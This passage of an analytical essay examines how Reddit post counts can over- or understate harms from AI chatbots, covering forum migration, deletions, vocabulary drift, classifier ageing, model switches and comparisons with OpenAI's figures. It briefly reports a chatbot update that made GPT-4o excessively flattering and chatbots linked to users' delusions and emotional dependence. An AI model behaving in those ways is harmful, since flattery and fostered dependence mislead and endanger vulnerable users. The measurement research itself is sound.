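The same could happen with posts about AI harms. If a forum gets 10,000 posts a month and 300 of them are about AI companions, the share is 3%. If the people who write 200 of those posts move to a new forum for companion users, the share in the old forum drops to about 1%. Researchers could get 3% again by counting the two forums together, but only if they know the new one exists.

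Rowe and colleagues' study is less vulnerable to these changes because it covers 1,000 subreddits. A tracker limited to r/ChatGPT would have missed the grief over AI companions that they found in r/CharacterAI and r/ChatGPTcomplaints.

When a company closes a product, its forum probably gets a burst of posts from people who have lost something, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and then goes quiet because people have less reason to visit. The tracker rises and then falls, but the fall doesn't mean that anyone has recovered. Restricting who can use a product may have a similar effect. After Character.AI restricted users under 18 in October 2025, a teenager who switched to another chatbot would have had little reason to keep posting in r/CharacterAI.

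Closures can also remove a forum's history from the data. Rowe and colleagues required each forum to have at least 60 posts in May and June 2026. A forum for a companion app that closed in 2025 could easily fall short of that, and its earlier posts would then be missing from the whole series.

### What seems worth posting

Dai and colleagues draw on research into domestication, the process by which a new technology becomes part of daily life. People want to talk about a device while it is strange, and stop once they are used to it. On this view, the posts on r/ChatGPT at any time show what users then consider worth posting about. They cite earlier studies in which novelty and strong feelings made people more likely to post.

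As people learned what ChatGPT was supposed to do, more of their requests for help were about its failures and fewer were about how to use it. In January 2023, 61% of these posts were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance, and 17% were complaints that it was not working as expected. By November 2025, those shares were 26% and 32%.

People may also post less about a harm once it seems ordinary. The first person who realises that they talk to a chatbot for six hours a day may write a long post about it. Someone who realises the same thing two years later, after reading dozens of such posts, may see no reason to add another. If the share of harmed people who post falls by 30% a year for this reason, the number of people harmed has to grow by 43% a year to keep the count of posts level. If it grows more slowly than that, a tracker would show an improvement even though more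 people are being harmed.

Sudden harms are less likely to fade in this way. Losing an AI companion in an update is a clear, dated event that provokes strong feelings, while losing touch with friends happens slowly, with no such event. Post counts will therefore tend to overstate sudden harms relative to gradual ones.

Dai and colleagues point out that they can't measure what makes a post seem worthwhile without data on actual use. Their explanation for the decline in programming posts is plausible, but the move to other forums would produce the same decline.

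### How large the bursts are

Publicity, by contrast, increases reporting. Television coverage in New Zealand, for example, multiplied reports of side effects from an antidepressant. The table compares that case with three measurements of how posting changed after companies released AI models.

| Event | What researchers counted | Increase | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 release | All posts on r/ChatGPT | 5 to 6 times | First week |
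| GPT-5 release | Posts about OpenAI's models in 20 forums | 1.2 times | 46 days |
| DeepSeek R1 release | Posts about DeepSeek's models in 20 forums | 19 times | 25 days |
| Television coverage of the antidepressant | Side-effect reports | 13 times | 4 months |

The first two rows suggest that the reaction to GPT-5 was intense but short. The samples differ, but if posting had continued at the first week's pace, the increase over 46 days should have been much larger than 20%. The antidepressant reports stayed high for months, as the news programme kept covering the story. A long-running lawsuit over a chatbot might resemble the antidepressant case more than a model release, because each hearing can bring new coverage.

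The GPT-5 burst also shows how much depends on whether researchers use counts or shares. At least 406 of that week's posts were complaints that involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. Posts about therapy and companionship never made up more than about 7% of the forum, which comes to about 60 in an ordinary week. By count, the increase was nearly sevenfold. As a share of that week's 4,898 posts, it was only from about 7% to 8%, because posts on other subjects increased almost as much. (The 406 posts fit a somewhat broader definition, so the true increases were probably smaller.)

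A burst of posts can even hide a harm that is measured as a share of all posts. Four posts a day about dependence are 3.2% of the 125 posts on an ordinary day, but 0.6% of the roughly 700 a day that r/ChatGPT received after the GPT-5 release. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Rowe and colleagues plot both counts and shares, which makes it easier to notice when the two diverge.

Neither team tested whether news stories or lawsuits raised the number of posts about AI harm. In the r/ChatGPT data, the share of posts in which people wrote about their attachment to AI peaked in April 2025, as did the shares about AI consciousness and about giving ChatGPT a name. The earliest press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT that Dai and colleagues could find appeared in *Rolling Stone* that May, and many others followed. If this coverage had made people much more willing to write about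 their attachment, the share of such posts should have risen after April.

At the end of April, OpenAI withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o so flattering, which may have reduced attachment itself. News coverage may also have embarrassed people into silence or driven them to more sympathetic forums, in which case news about a harm would lower the tracker's reading. Posts about therapy, which carry less stigma, kept rising until the study ended in November.

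Some of the publicity probably led people to post commentary. Among posts on r/ChatGPT that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. Many of these posts may be opinions about other people's problems. A detector has to separate them from personal accounts, as the flu researchers had to on Twitter.

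### Moderators, votes and ranking

Moderators can quickly change a forum's mix of posts. In mid-2024 r/ChatGPT changed its policy, which Dai and colleagues think partly explains why fewer users shared their own projects there. A rule like that raises the share of posts about harm by removing unrelated posts. A rule that required all complaints about a retired model to go in a single thread would lower that share, because hundreds of posts would become comments, which neither PuLSE nor Rowe and colleagues' system counts.

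Ranking has a less visible effect. Rijo reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wrote that everybody used to see the same Reddit, but that the site is now too big to work without personalisation. PuLSE ignores posts with fewer than two comments, so if a change in ranking meant that fewer people saw a certain kind of confession, more of those posts would drop out of the data. PuLSE's developers also gave more weight to posts with many votes and comments when they trained the model that defined the subjects for their three-year study, so popular posts had more influence on what the study could find.

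The direction of this error depends on the change, and outsiders can't easily tell when Reddit has made one. Google's changes to its search engine posed the same problem for GFT.

### Who can still collect the posts

For years, researchers got most of their Reddit data from Pushshift, an archive that copied posts soon after they appeared. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs read the site. Reddit cut off Pushshift in May and later allowed only moderators to use it. In June, moderators of thousands of subreddits temporarily closed them in protest, which left a gap in many data series. The charges began in July.

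An archive made at the time of posting keeps deleted posts that a collection made years later would miss. About 21% of the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected had been deleted or removed. If people are quicker to delete confessions than other posts, old confessions will be scarcer in the data than new ones, and confessions will seem to have become more common.

If users delete 2% of their posts about dependence every month and 1% of their other posts, 48% of the dependence posts and 70% of the others will remain after three years. Dependence posts would then make up a share about 44% higher among new posts than among three-year-old posts, even if the true share never changed. This would be a serious error when measuring a small trend, but it couldn't produce anything like the fourfold rise in therapy posts on r/ChatGPT.

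Access to Reddit's data now depends largely on the company's permission and on money. Reddit licenses its data to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and to OpenAI (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). So two of the companies whose products people complain about have paid for access that most university researchers couldn't afford. Huffman has said that commercial agreements let Reddit decide what buyers can use the data for and how they present it.

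Rowe and colleagues took their posts from an existing crawl of public Reddit pages, run by an organisation that some of them belong to. They plan to publish summaries of the 575,000 flagged posts but not the original text. Other researchers will be able to check how the team sorted the summaries, but not whether the filter missed posts. Google revealed much less than this about GFT's queries.

### Fewer visitors from Google, and a login screen

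About half of Reddit's traffic came from Google Search in November 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit* (2025). By October 2026, visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week on average. Huffman's leading explanation is that Google now answers many questions itself with AI, though EconoTimes notes that Reddit hasn't measured how much this contributed.

Logged-out readers account for most of the loss, and the number of logged-in users was still growing in the third quarter, so the immediate effect on posting should be small. In the longer term, fewer people may discover Reddit when they need it. Someone who searches for "can't stop talking to AI" might once have found a thread, opened an account and added their own story. Now they may read an AI-generated answer and never reach the site.

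Measuring harm posts as a share of all posts corrects for a change in the number of newcomers only if newcomers write the same proportion of harm posts as of other posts. If newcomers write 80% of posts about dependence and 50% of other posts, and a fifth of them stop arriving, dependence posts fall by 16% and other posts by 10%. The share of posts about dependence then falls by about 7%, even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

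On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced plans to become a site mainly for people who log in, after two decades in which almost anyone could read almost everything on it. Fischer reports that the company wants to show people more relevant posts, sell better-targeted advertising and stop other companies from copying its data. Reddit will start testing the change outside the United States before the end of the year. Users won't have to give their real names.

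The posting rate could rise or fall as a result. If one in ten of the logged-out visitors opened an account, the number of logged-in users would grow by about 15%, and some of the new members would post. But people who already have accounts may become more cautious about intimate subjects if they feel Reddit is tracking them more closely.

The effect on data collection is easier to predict. Most unauthorised copying happens on pages that anyone can read without logging in, so Reddit has most reason to restrict those pages. Crawlers that follow Reddit's rules could also lose access to them. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still be able to read the page they land on. If crawlers can reach only such pages, they will collect mostly popular posts and miss those with few readers.

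### AI-written posts and fake ones

AI now writes some of the text on Reddit. One of the topics in Dai and colleagues' study consists of long, poetic passages that ChatGPT appears to have written, often about its own supposed feelings. These passages made up 1.0% of posts in January 2023 and 6.8% in April 2025. The people who posted them were mostly sharing a conversation rather than committing fraud, but software may mistake a chatbot's declaration of love for a user's. The figures cover only one easily recognised style and give little indication of how many ordinary-looking posts AI has written.

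Readers can't be relied on to notice AI-written comments. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months. Some of the invented personas claimed to have experienced trauma. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

A small tracker would be easy to distort on purpose. Therapy posts make up about 3% of r/ChatGPT, or roughly four a day. Four convincing fake posts a day would double the count, and new accounts wouldn't look suspicious because so many genuine posts come from newcomers. A rival company or someone suing OpenAI might have a motive. Rowe and colleagues' broader collection is somewhat harder to distort, but its dependency category still receives only about 35 posts a day across 1,000 forums.

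Making a harm look smaller by adding posts is much harder. To halve the share of therapy posts on r/ChatGPT, someone would have to add about 125 unrelated posts every day. It would be easier to report genuine posts until moderators removed them, or to insult the writers until they stopped posting. Manipulators would therefore be more likely to use fake posts to raise a tracker's figure and attacks on real users to lower it. Neither study looked for such manipulation.

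### Which corrections help

A comparison subreddit is one affected by the same changes to Reddit but not by the harm being tracked, such as a forum for people trying to stop gambling. If posts about AI dependence fall by 30% after a login requirement, and posts in the gambling forum fall by 20%, the requirement leaves a 12.5% fall unexplained (1 − 0.70/0.80). This assumes that both groups react to the requirement in the same way.

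The table shows how each change would probably affect the share of posts about a harm and which methods would correct for it. The panel here follows established accounts across all of Reddit.

| Change | Effect on the share | Use shares | Fixed panel | Comparison subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit gains users of every kind | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users move to a specialised forum | Down in the old forum | No | Yes | No |
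| An unrelated burst of posts | Down | No, counts are better | Partly | No |
| Users delete old confessions | Up over time | No | No | Partly |
| Reddit requires a login | Either way | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fake accounts post about the harm | Up | No | Yes | No |
| The harm becomes routine | Down | No | No | No |
| News coverage of the harm | Usually up | No | No | No |

None of these methods works for the changes in the last two rows, because those changes affect how willing people are to write about one particular harm. Members of a fixed panel read the same news and get used to the same things as everyone else, and people in a gambling forum have no reason to change what they post. The only remaining option is to survey harmed people repeatedly.

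The login requirement is the easiest of these changes to study, because Reddit will introduce it in some countries before others. Researchers could compare how much posting changes in the test countries' national forums and in similar forums elsewhere. They would need to start collecting data before the tests begin, but as of October 29 Reddit had not named the countries.

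## 2023 to 2026: changing vocabulary and models that read it

If harmed people started using different words, a detector could miss more of their posts, even when the same share of them kept posting. In the equation for flagged posts, this changes s, the detector's recall, and often f, its rate of false flags.

### New words, new meanings and new members

People sometimes adopt new words for old things. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) describes a community promoting eating disorders whose members respelled their hashtags to get around a ban. A filter for only the original spelling would have shown the subject declining. In August 2026, Tangermann's *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* reported that a developer had coined "meat proxy" for someone who forwards AI-generated text or code without checking it. People did this before the term existed, but no earlier keyword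 list could have included the term.

In Dai and colleagues' fitted trends for r/ChatGPT, posts about "hallucinations" rose eightfold over the three years, while posts about false or fabricated information rose by about 30%. Much of the first increase probably came from users learning the term, but someone who counted that word alone would have concluded that ChatGPT was making things up far more often.

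"Hallucination" has also gained a new meaning. Psychiatrists use it for seeing or hearing things that aren't there, so a keyword list for psychosis would also pick up complaints about chatbots inventing citations.

A forum's language also changes as members join and leave. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues studied this in *No country for old members* (2013), using more than ten years of posts from two beer websites. They compared each member's wording with what was usual on the site at the time. On one site, people could write "aroma" or just "S", for smell, according to a blog post about the study, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*. New members learned the local vocabulary, then began to invent terms and pick up other people's. Whether they stayed for one year or ten, they mostly stopped adapting about a third of the way through their time on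 the site.

Newcomers and long-time members may therefore describe the same problem differently. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of such research, cites a breast cancer forum where long-time members used the forum's own jargon and a very informal style. A detector trained mostly on their posts could miss a newcomer's post that described the same experience in plain words.

Reddit users don't settle down in quite this way. Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, followed 157,000 people who had each posted at least 50 times, and found that they kept trying new subreddits and adopting the language of each. On r/ChatGPT, most people post only once, and few stay long enough for their language to stop changing. The subreddit's vocabulary probably changes mainly because new people bring new words.

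### How "AI psychosis" spread

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* points out that the phrase "AI psychosis" came into use only later. Press reports of such cases began in the spring of 2025.

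According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung et al., 2025), researchers and journalists were using "AI psychosis", "ChatGPT psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis" interchangeably by September 2025. The paper defined "AI psychosis" broadly, as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. By contrast, Hudon and Stip (2025) used the term only as a descriptive label, and *You're Not Crazy*, a report on a 26-year-old patient, used the narrower "AI-associated psychosis".

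In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) objected that Yeung and colleagues' definition would include someone with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia got worse, although that person hasn't lost touch with reality. They also found people applying the term "AI psychosis" to cases as different as feeling in contact with angelic beings and falling in love with a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) mentions that "AI-associated delusions" has been proposed instead, because most reported cases involve delusions and not other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations.

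Outside medicine, the meaning of "AI psychosis" became even looser. In July, Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* (2026) quoted the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto on "entire companies right now under heavy AI psychosis", meaning that they were too excited about AI to discuss it rationally. In September, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) used the term in its title but covered psychological harm from AI in general. In November, hev mind's *I feel ya* (2026), a post about burnout among software engineers, linked to that article.

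These sources show how widely the meaning varies, but not how common each meaning is on Reddit. They still rule out a simple count of the phrase as a measure of the harm. Such a count would have missed the harm in 2023 and 2024, when it would have been close to zero however many people had delusions. It would then have risen as the name spread, and by 2026 it would have exaggerated the harm by including remarks about overexcited managers.

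Researchers could add new terms to their lists as they appear, though many don't last. Stewart and Eisenstein found in *Making "fetch" happen* that new words on Reddit were more likely to succeed if people used them in a wide range of phrases, so researchers could use that range to help decide which terms to add.

### What "chatbot" came to mean on r/ChatGPT

The word "chatbot" hasn't changed its dictionary meaning, but on r/ChatGPT people now use it in different conversations.

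| | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts using "bot" or "chatbot", as a share of all posts | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Of these, about psychological effects on people | 1% | 24% |
| Of these, about building or improving chatbots | 17% | 9% |
| Of these, expressing anger | 0% | 19% |

A tracker that counted the word would have shown interest in chatbots falling by more than half. But the share of forum posts that used the word to discuss psychological effects rose about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.31% (the first two rows multiplied).

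Dai and colleagues suggest that people who had got used to ChatGPT stopped calling it a chatbot, while those who still did were increasingly raising concerns about it. The percentages are uncertain because few posts used either word. At the forum's average of 125 posts a day, about 49 posts would have done so in November 2025, and about 12 of those would have discussed psychological effects. The underlying share could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 38%, but the rise from 1% is still too large to be chance.

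### Old features that missed the rise in therapy posts

In the most direct test of an outdated detector, Dai and colleagues ran PuLSE with sets of features learned at different times. For each set, the table shows the feature closest to therapy and when it would have raised an alert if monitored alone. Monitoring started soon after PuLSE learned the later sets.

| Features learned from posts up to | Closest feature | Alert |
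|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Using ChatGPT as a therapist | Never |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | December 19, 2024 |
| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | October 20, 2024 |

The earliest set had a therapy feature, but it raised no alerts in any of the tests, even though the share of therapy posts roughly quadrupled by November 2025. Dai and colleagues think the feature was too weak or didn't capture what later therapy posts were like. The outdated detector therefore missed a real rise. This error is the opposite of GFT's overestimate in 2012/13 and resembles its failure in the spring of 2009, when people with flu searched in different words.

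The test doesn't prove that changing language was the cause. PuLSE learned the first features from only 16 weeks of posts. At average volume, those weeks would have included about 100 posts about therapy, compared with more than 400 by April 2024, so the feature may have been poor from the start. GPT-4.1 mini labelled every post, so the researchers could check this by calculating what share of the labelled therapy posts the old feature recognised each year. A share that fell over time would suggest that the language had changed, while a share that was low throughout would suggest that the feature was always poor.

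In live use, PuLSE would have replaced the first features in September 2023, when its error on new posts became too large. But PuLSE averages that error over all posts, and therapy posts never made up much more than 3% of the forum, so their language could change considerably without triggering an update.

Updates can also add new names late, because PuLSE relearns its features from all the posts so far, including years of posts written before those names were in use. Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini in February 2024. The features PuLSE learned that April still included one for Bard, and a feature for Gemini appeared only in the next update, a year later.

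### When harm doubles and the count stays flat

A detector that gradually gets worse can completely hide a growing harm. In this invented example, the number of people harmed doubles in two years while the detector's recall falls by half. The posting rate stays at 1%, and the forum gets 100,000 posts in each of the months compared.

| | First month | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed (H) | 50,000 | 100,000 |
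| Posts about the harm (H × d) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of these recognised (s) | 80% | 40% |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Flagged share of all posts | 0.45% | 0.45% |

Reading the flagged posts wouldn't expose the problem, because precision is 89% in both months. It shows up in the unflagged posts, where the number of missed reports has grown from 100 to 600. Someone who read 3,000 random unflagged posts from each month would find about 3 reports of harm in the first month and about 18 two years later. That difference is large enough to notice, but finding it takes a lot of reading.

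### How quickly classifiers age

Recall could plausibly halve in two years, since some classifiers have deteriorated faster than that. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested one that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In 52 weeks, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, slightly worse than random guessing. Retraining it every three months restored much of the accuracy each time.

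A harm detector would probably stay accurate for longer. Each new product can change what people find engaging, but someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot will describe much the same experience from one year to the next.

Language models also do worse on text from years other than the one they were trained on. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) took models that were each trained on text from one year and tested them on text from earlier and later years. They did best on nearby years, and their performance fell faster for later text than for earlier text. This matters for a live tracker, which always reads text written after its model was trained. The study measured how well models predict text, not how well they classify it, so it doesn't show how much recall a detector would lose.

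*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites experiments in which newer models were more capable than older ones but often got worse faster on tasks about events after their release.

### Language models cope better, until someone updates them

Large language models should still handle new wording better than keyword lists or small classifiers, because researchers can describe the harm instead of listing words for it. If researchers ask the model to find people who have lost touch with reality after long conversations with an AI, it can flag someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission, even if the post never mentions psychosis.

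The r/ChatGPT study partly supports this. GPT-4.1 mini's labels showed the rise in therapy posts that PuLSE's oldest features missed. But the comparison favours GPT-4.1 mini because it is newer than most of the posts it labelled.

The disadvantage is that companies keep changing these models. Dai and colleagues cite two studies that repeatedly gave language models the same prompts and recorded how the answers changed. Researchers can often choose a fixed version, but only until the company withdraws it. OpenAI retired GPT-3 and other older models in January 2024, so a tracker that started with one of them in 2023 would have had to switch within about a year.

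Switching models can change a count. In an example that again uses invented numbers, the old model has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 0.05% of other posts, while the new one has a recall of 90% but wrongly flags 0.25%.

| True share of posts about the harm | Flagged by the old model | Flagged by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 1.15% |
| 2% | 1.65% | 2.05% |

If the switch happens while the true share doubles, the tracker's reading rises 141%, from 0.85% to 2.05%. If the true share stays at 1%, the reading still rises 35%. This error appears overnight, unlike that of an ageing classifier, which gets worse gradually, and it is easy to mistake for the effect of a news event or product release.

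### Keeping the figures comparable

One remedy is to run both versions of the model on the same posts for a while. In the example, doing this while the true share was 1% would show that the new version flags 1.35 times as many posts as the old one. Dividing the new version's later figures by 1.35 removes the artificial jump and leaves a rise of 78%.

PuLSE needs a similar overlap because each update produces a new, unordered set of features. Dai and colleagues run the old and new sets on the same posts and score the similarity of each pair of features. The score is 1 if two features are active on the same posts in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active on the same post. To decide what counts as a match, they repeatedly shuffle the scores to see how much similarity arises by chance. The results show whether an old feature has one counterpart, has split into several, has merged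 with another or has disappeared. If the therapy feature had split in two and only one half were tracked, therapy posts would appear to have fallen.

Researchers can also rescore all the old posts with the new model, so that the whole series comes from one version. This avoids relying on a ratio from a single month, which might not suit periods with a different mix of posts. It shouldn't cost much, judging by the low price of Rowe and colleagues' processing. But researchers need the original text, because they couldn't repeat the filtering with only Rowe and colleagues' planned summaries. The new model may also score old posts more accurately than posts written after its training. Its recall would then be higher for the past than for the present, and a rising harm would seem to grow more slowly than it did.

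Neither method recovers the true doubling in the example. Rescoring also gives a rise of 78%, because the new model's false positives inflate the lower figure proportionally more. To correct this, researchers need to measure the new model's error rates by having people label a fresh random sample of posts from each period. With those rates, the standard correction for misclassified posts converts 1.15% and 2.05% back to 1% and 2%.

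Developers can use the same samples to retrain an ageing classifier, but the samples always arrive after the vocabulary has changed. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) points out that labels for future text don't exist when developers build a model. If new labels arrive every three months, a detector could miss a new expression for most of that time.

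Labellers' standards can also change. Someone working from Yeung and colleagues' definition of "AI psychosis" would include many posts that someone persuaded by Nielsen and Osler would leave out. Labelling should be more consistent if the instructions describe specific experiences, such as believing that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission, instead of using the term "AI psychosis". Researchers could also mix some posts from earlier samples into each new batch without telling the labellers. If the labellers flagged more of those old posts than the previous labellers had, their standards would have changed, and part of any apparent rise in harm would come from that.

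## 2025 and 2026: checking Reddit counts against other measures of harm

Google could measure GFT's errors because CDC published ILINet's figures weekly, with a delay of no more than about two weeks, using a fixed definition and no search data. No measure of chatbot harm has all of these advantages, and several candidates measure use or publicity instead.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closest to a count of affected people. The company estimated how common signs of each of three problems were in ChatGPT conversations.

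| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

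Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of emotional attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but it gives no new percentages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, gives none either. The October 2025 percentages therefore appear to be the newest, and they are more than a year old.

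OpenAI's definition is close to what Reddit researchers look for. It separates healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's count also includes people who never post on Reddit. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The company's software could have detected this at the time, but Reddit trackers and medical records could not.

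The main difficulty is that few users have these problems. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. If a third of the 0.15% flagged for attachment were false positives, an update that doubled them would raise the figure to 0.20% even if no user's health had changed. OpenAI published no error rates for these estimates. It reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether a user was unwell.

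People can check only a small part of this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its tools will change. The company has a stake in the result. In February 2026 a California court was combining several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding, which may make OpenAI more cautious about publishing counts of distressed users.

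Company logs show only what a product's own users do with it, and Reddit helps fill that gap. Rowe and colleagues found posts by people whose doctors or other professionals had put their personal information into an AI tool without their consent. These posters may never have used the tool themselves.

### A monthly series that measures use

OpenAI does publish one regular series, *Signals individual data* (2026). It covers July 2024 to September 2026 and came out on October 26, less than four weeks after the last month it covers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that a language model sorts 1 million messages a month by subject, using the same written instructions as OpenAI's 2025 usage study.

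The sample leaves out business accounts, people under 18, and users who have deleted their accounts or don't let OpenAI train on their data. People who discuss their private lives with a chatbot may be more likely to opt out of training. If more of them opt out each year, personal subjects will seem to be declining.

The series measures what people talk about, not whether it harms them, but it is still useful for testing a Reddit count. Dai and colleagues suggested that posts about programming became rarer on r/ChatGPT because coding with ChatGPT had become too ordinary to post about. But Rijo reports that help with programming, maths and data analysis also fell as a share of messages, from 13.5% in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. So the drop in posts may partly reflect a real change in what people use ChatGPT for. The comparison is loose, because the two datasets overlap for only 17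 months and the message figures exclude Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent, which people may now use for much of this work.

### Why 30.5% and 1.9% can both be right

There is one published comparison of posts and messages on emotional use. In the week after GPT-5's release, 406 of 1,332 complaints about it on r/ChatGPT, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's usage study had put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of messages. Dai and colleagues see the difference as "some evidence of the magnitude of impact", or at least of how large users felt the impact was. But the first percentage is a share of complaints and the second is a share of messages, so the difference doesn't support that conclusion, nor would it support a sceptic's claim that Reddit exaggerates emotional use sixteenfold.

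The Reddit figure is a share of complaints from a week when OpenAI had just removed a model that many of these users were attached to. The same 406 posts were about 8% of all posts that week.

The definitions differ too. Only 164 of the 406 posts had a therapy or companionship label. Dai and colleagues added 169 that criticised emotional limits on the models or described companion-like relationships, and 73 that expressed grief over lost conversations. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the 1.9% covers messages labelled "relationships/personal reflection", with games and role-play counted separately at 0.4%. A novelist who mourned GPT-4o's personality would count towards the Reddit figure, but most of their messages to ChatGPT would have been classified as writing.

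The share of messages is also a poor measure of the share of users. The table shows three invented situations, each of which produces both published percentages. In all three, everyone sends the same number of messages, and only emotionally engaged users send messages about feelings or relationships.

| | Few users | More users | Many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are emotionally engaged | 2% | 10% | 30% |
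| Share of their messages about feelings or relationships | 95% | 19% | 6% |
| Resulting share of all messages | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Their chance of posting a complaint, compared with other users | 22 times | 4 times | about equal |
| Resulting share of complaints | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |

The last column shows the case where Reddit doesn't overrepresent emotionally engaged users. Survey evidence makes this case more plausible than it looks. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). But many of them may have done so only occasionally, and those users would hardly have noticed a change of model.

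The number of complaints doesn't measure severity either. A post from someone irritated by GPT-5's colder tone counts the same as a post from someone unable to sleep from grief. If the update had broken ChatGPT's coding features instead, programmers would probably have written most of the complaints, without having suffered more than anyone else.

Figures from inside OpenAI vary even more. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that about 15% of conversations seek life advice and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is roughly 7% of all conversations, several times the 1.9% figure for messages. An employee gave the document to *The New York Times*, so these are not official statistics. OpenAI also found signs of heightened attachment in only 0.03% of messages. All of these figures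 could be accurate, but the level a Reddit tracker estimated would depend heavily on which one it was fitted to.

### Donated conversations and surveys

Some researchers obtain real conversations without relying on the company by asking people to donate their chat histories. Dai and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. Chowdhury and Garimella used conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that emotional engagement grew over time, as it did on r/ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues examined conversations in which users appeared to develop delusions.

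The first result is evidence that the rise on Reddit was more than a change in what people chose to post, since the donated messages were private when written. Each history also has dates, so one donation can show how a person's use changed over several years. But donors are volunteers. People who are ashamed of their conversations may refuse, and people in a severe crisis may be unable to take part. Researchers could estimate part of this bias by offering to pay a random sample of users to donate and comparing those who agree with those who don't, though they would still know little about the conversations of those who refuse.

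Surveys can reach people who neither post nor donate. In the survey Gawel describes, almost half of the AI users with severe psychological distress had sought help from these tools. That figure doesn't show whether the tools helped, did harm or made no difference. The answers also depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and a single survey can't show a trend.

OpenAI's monthly series leaves out teenagers. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that about two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than a human peer, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post that relays an NPR report. This preference might be an early sign of harm, though it isn't a harm in itself.

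A survey is also the most direct way to measure the posting rate, but it would have to be huge. If 0.15% of users are heavily attached to a chatbot, a survey of 2,000 users would include about three of them. If a broader definition of dependence covered 5% of users, and 1% of those had posted about it, researchers would need to survey 200,000 users to find 100 who had posted. Recruiting through clinics or support groups would be cheaper, but people who seek help may also be more willing to write about their problems.

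### Clinics, news reports and regulators

Clinical records are the obvious source for severe harms such as psychosis, because a professional has assessed the patient. But chatbot use gets into the record only if the patient or a relative mentions it, or the doctor asks, and somebody writes it down. As more doctors read about "AI psychosis", more of them will ask, so the number of recorded cases will rise even if the number of actual cases doesn't, as may have happened with reports of muscle breakdown in France.

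Much of the published clinical evidence consists of individual case reports, which can't give a rate. A network like ILINet could measure one by having, for example, 100 psychiatric emergency departments ask every new patient the same question about chatbot use. Each week, the departments would report how many new patients they saw and in how many cases a chatbot seemed to play a part. Asking everyone would keep the count from rising just because doctors had become more alert to the problem. The network would still miss most people whose dependence never leads to an emergency.

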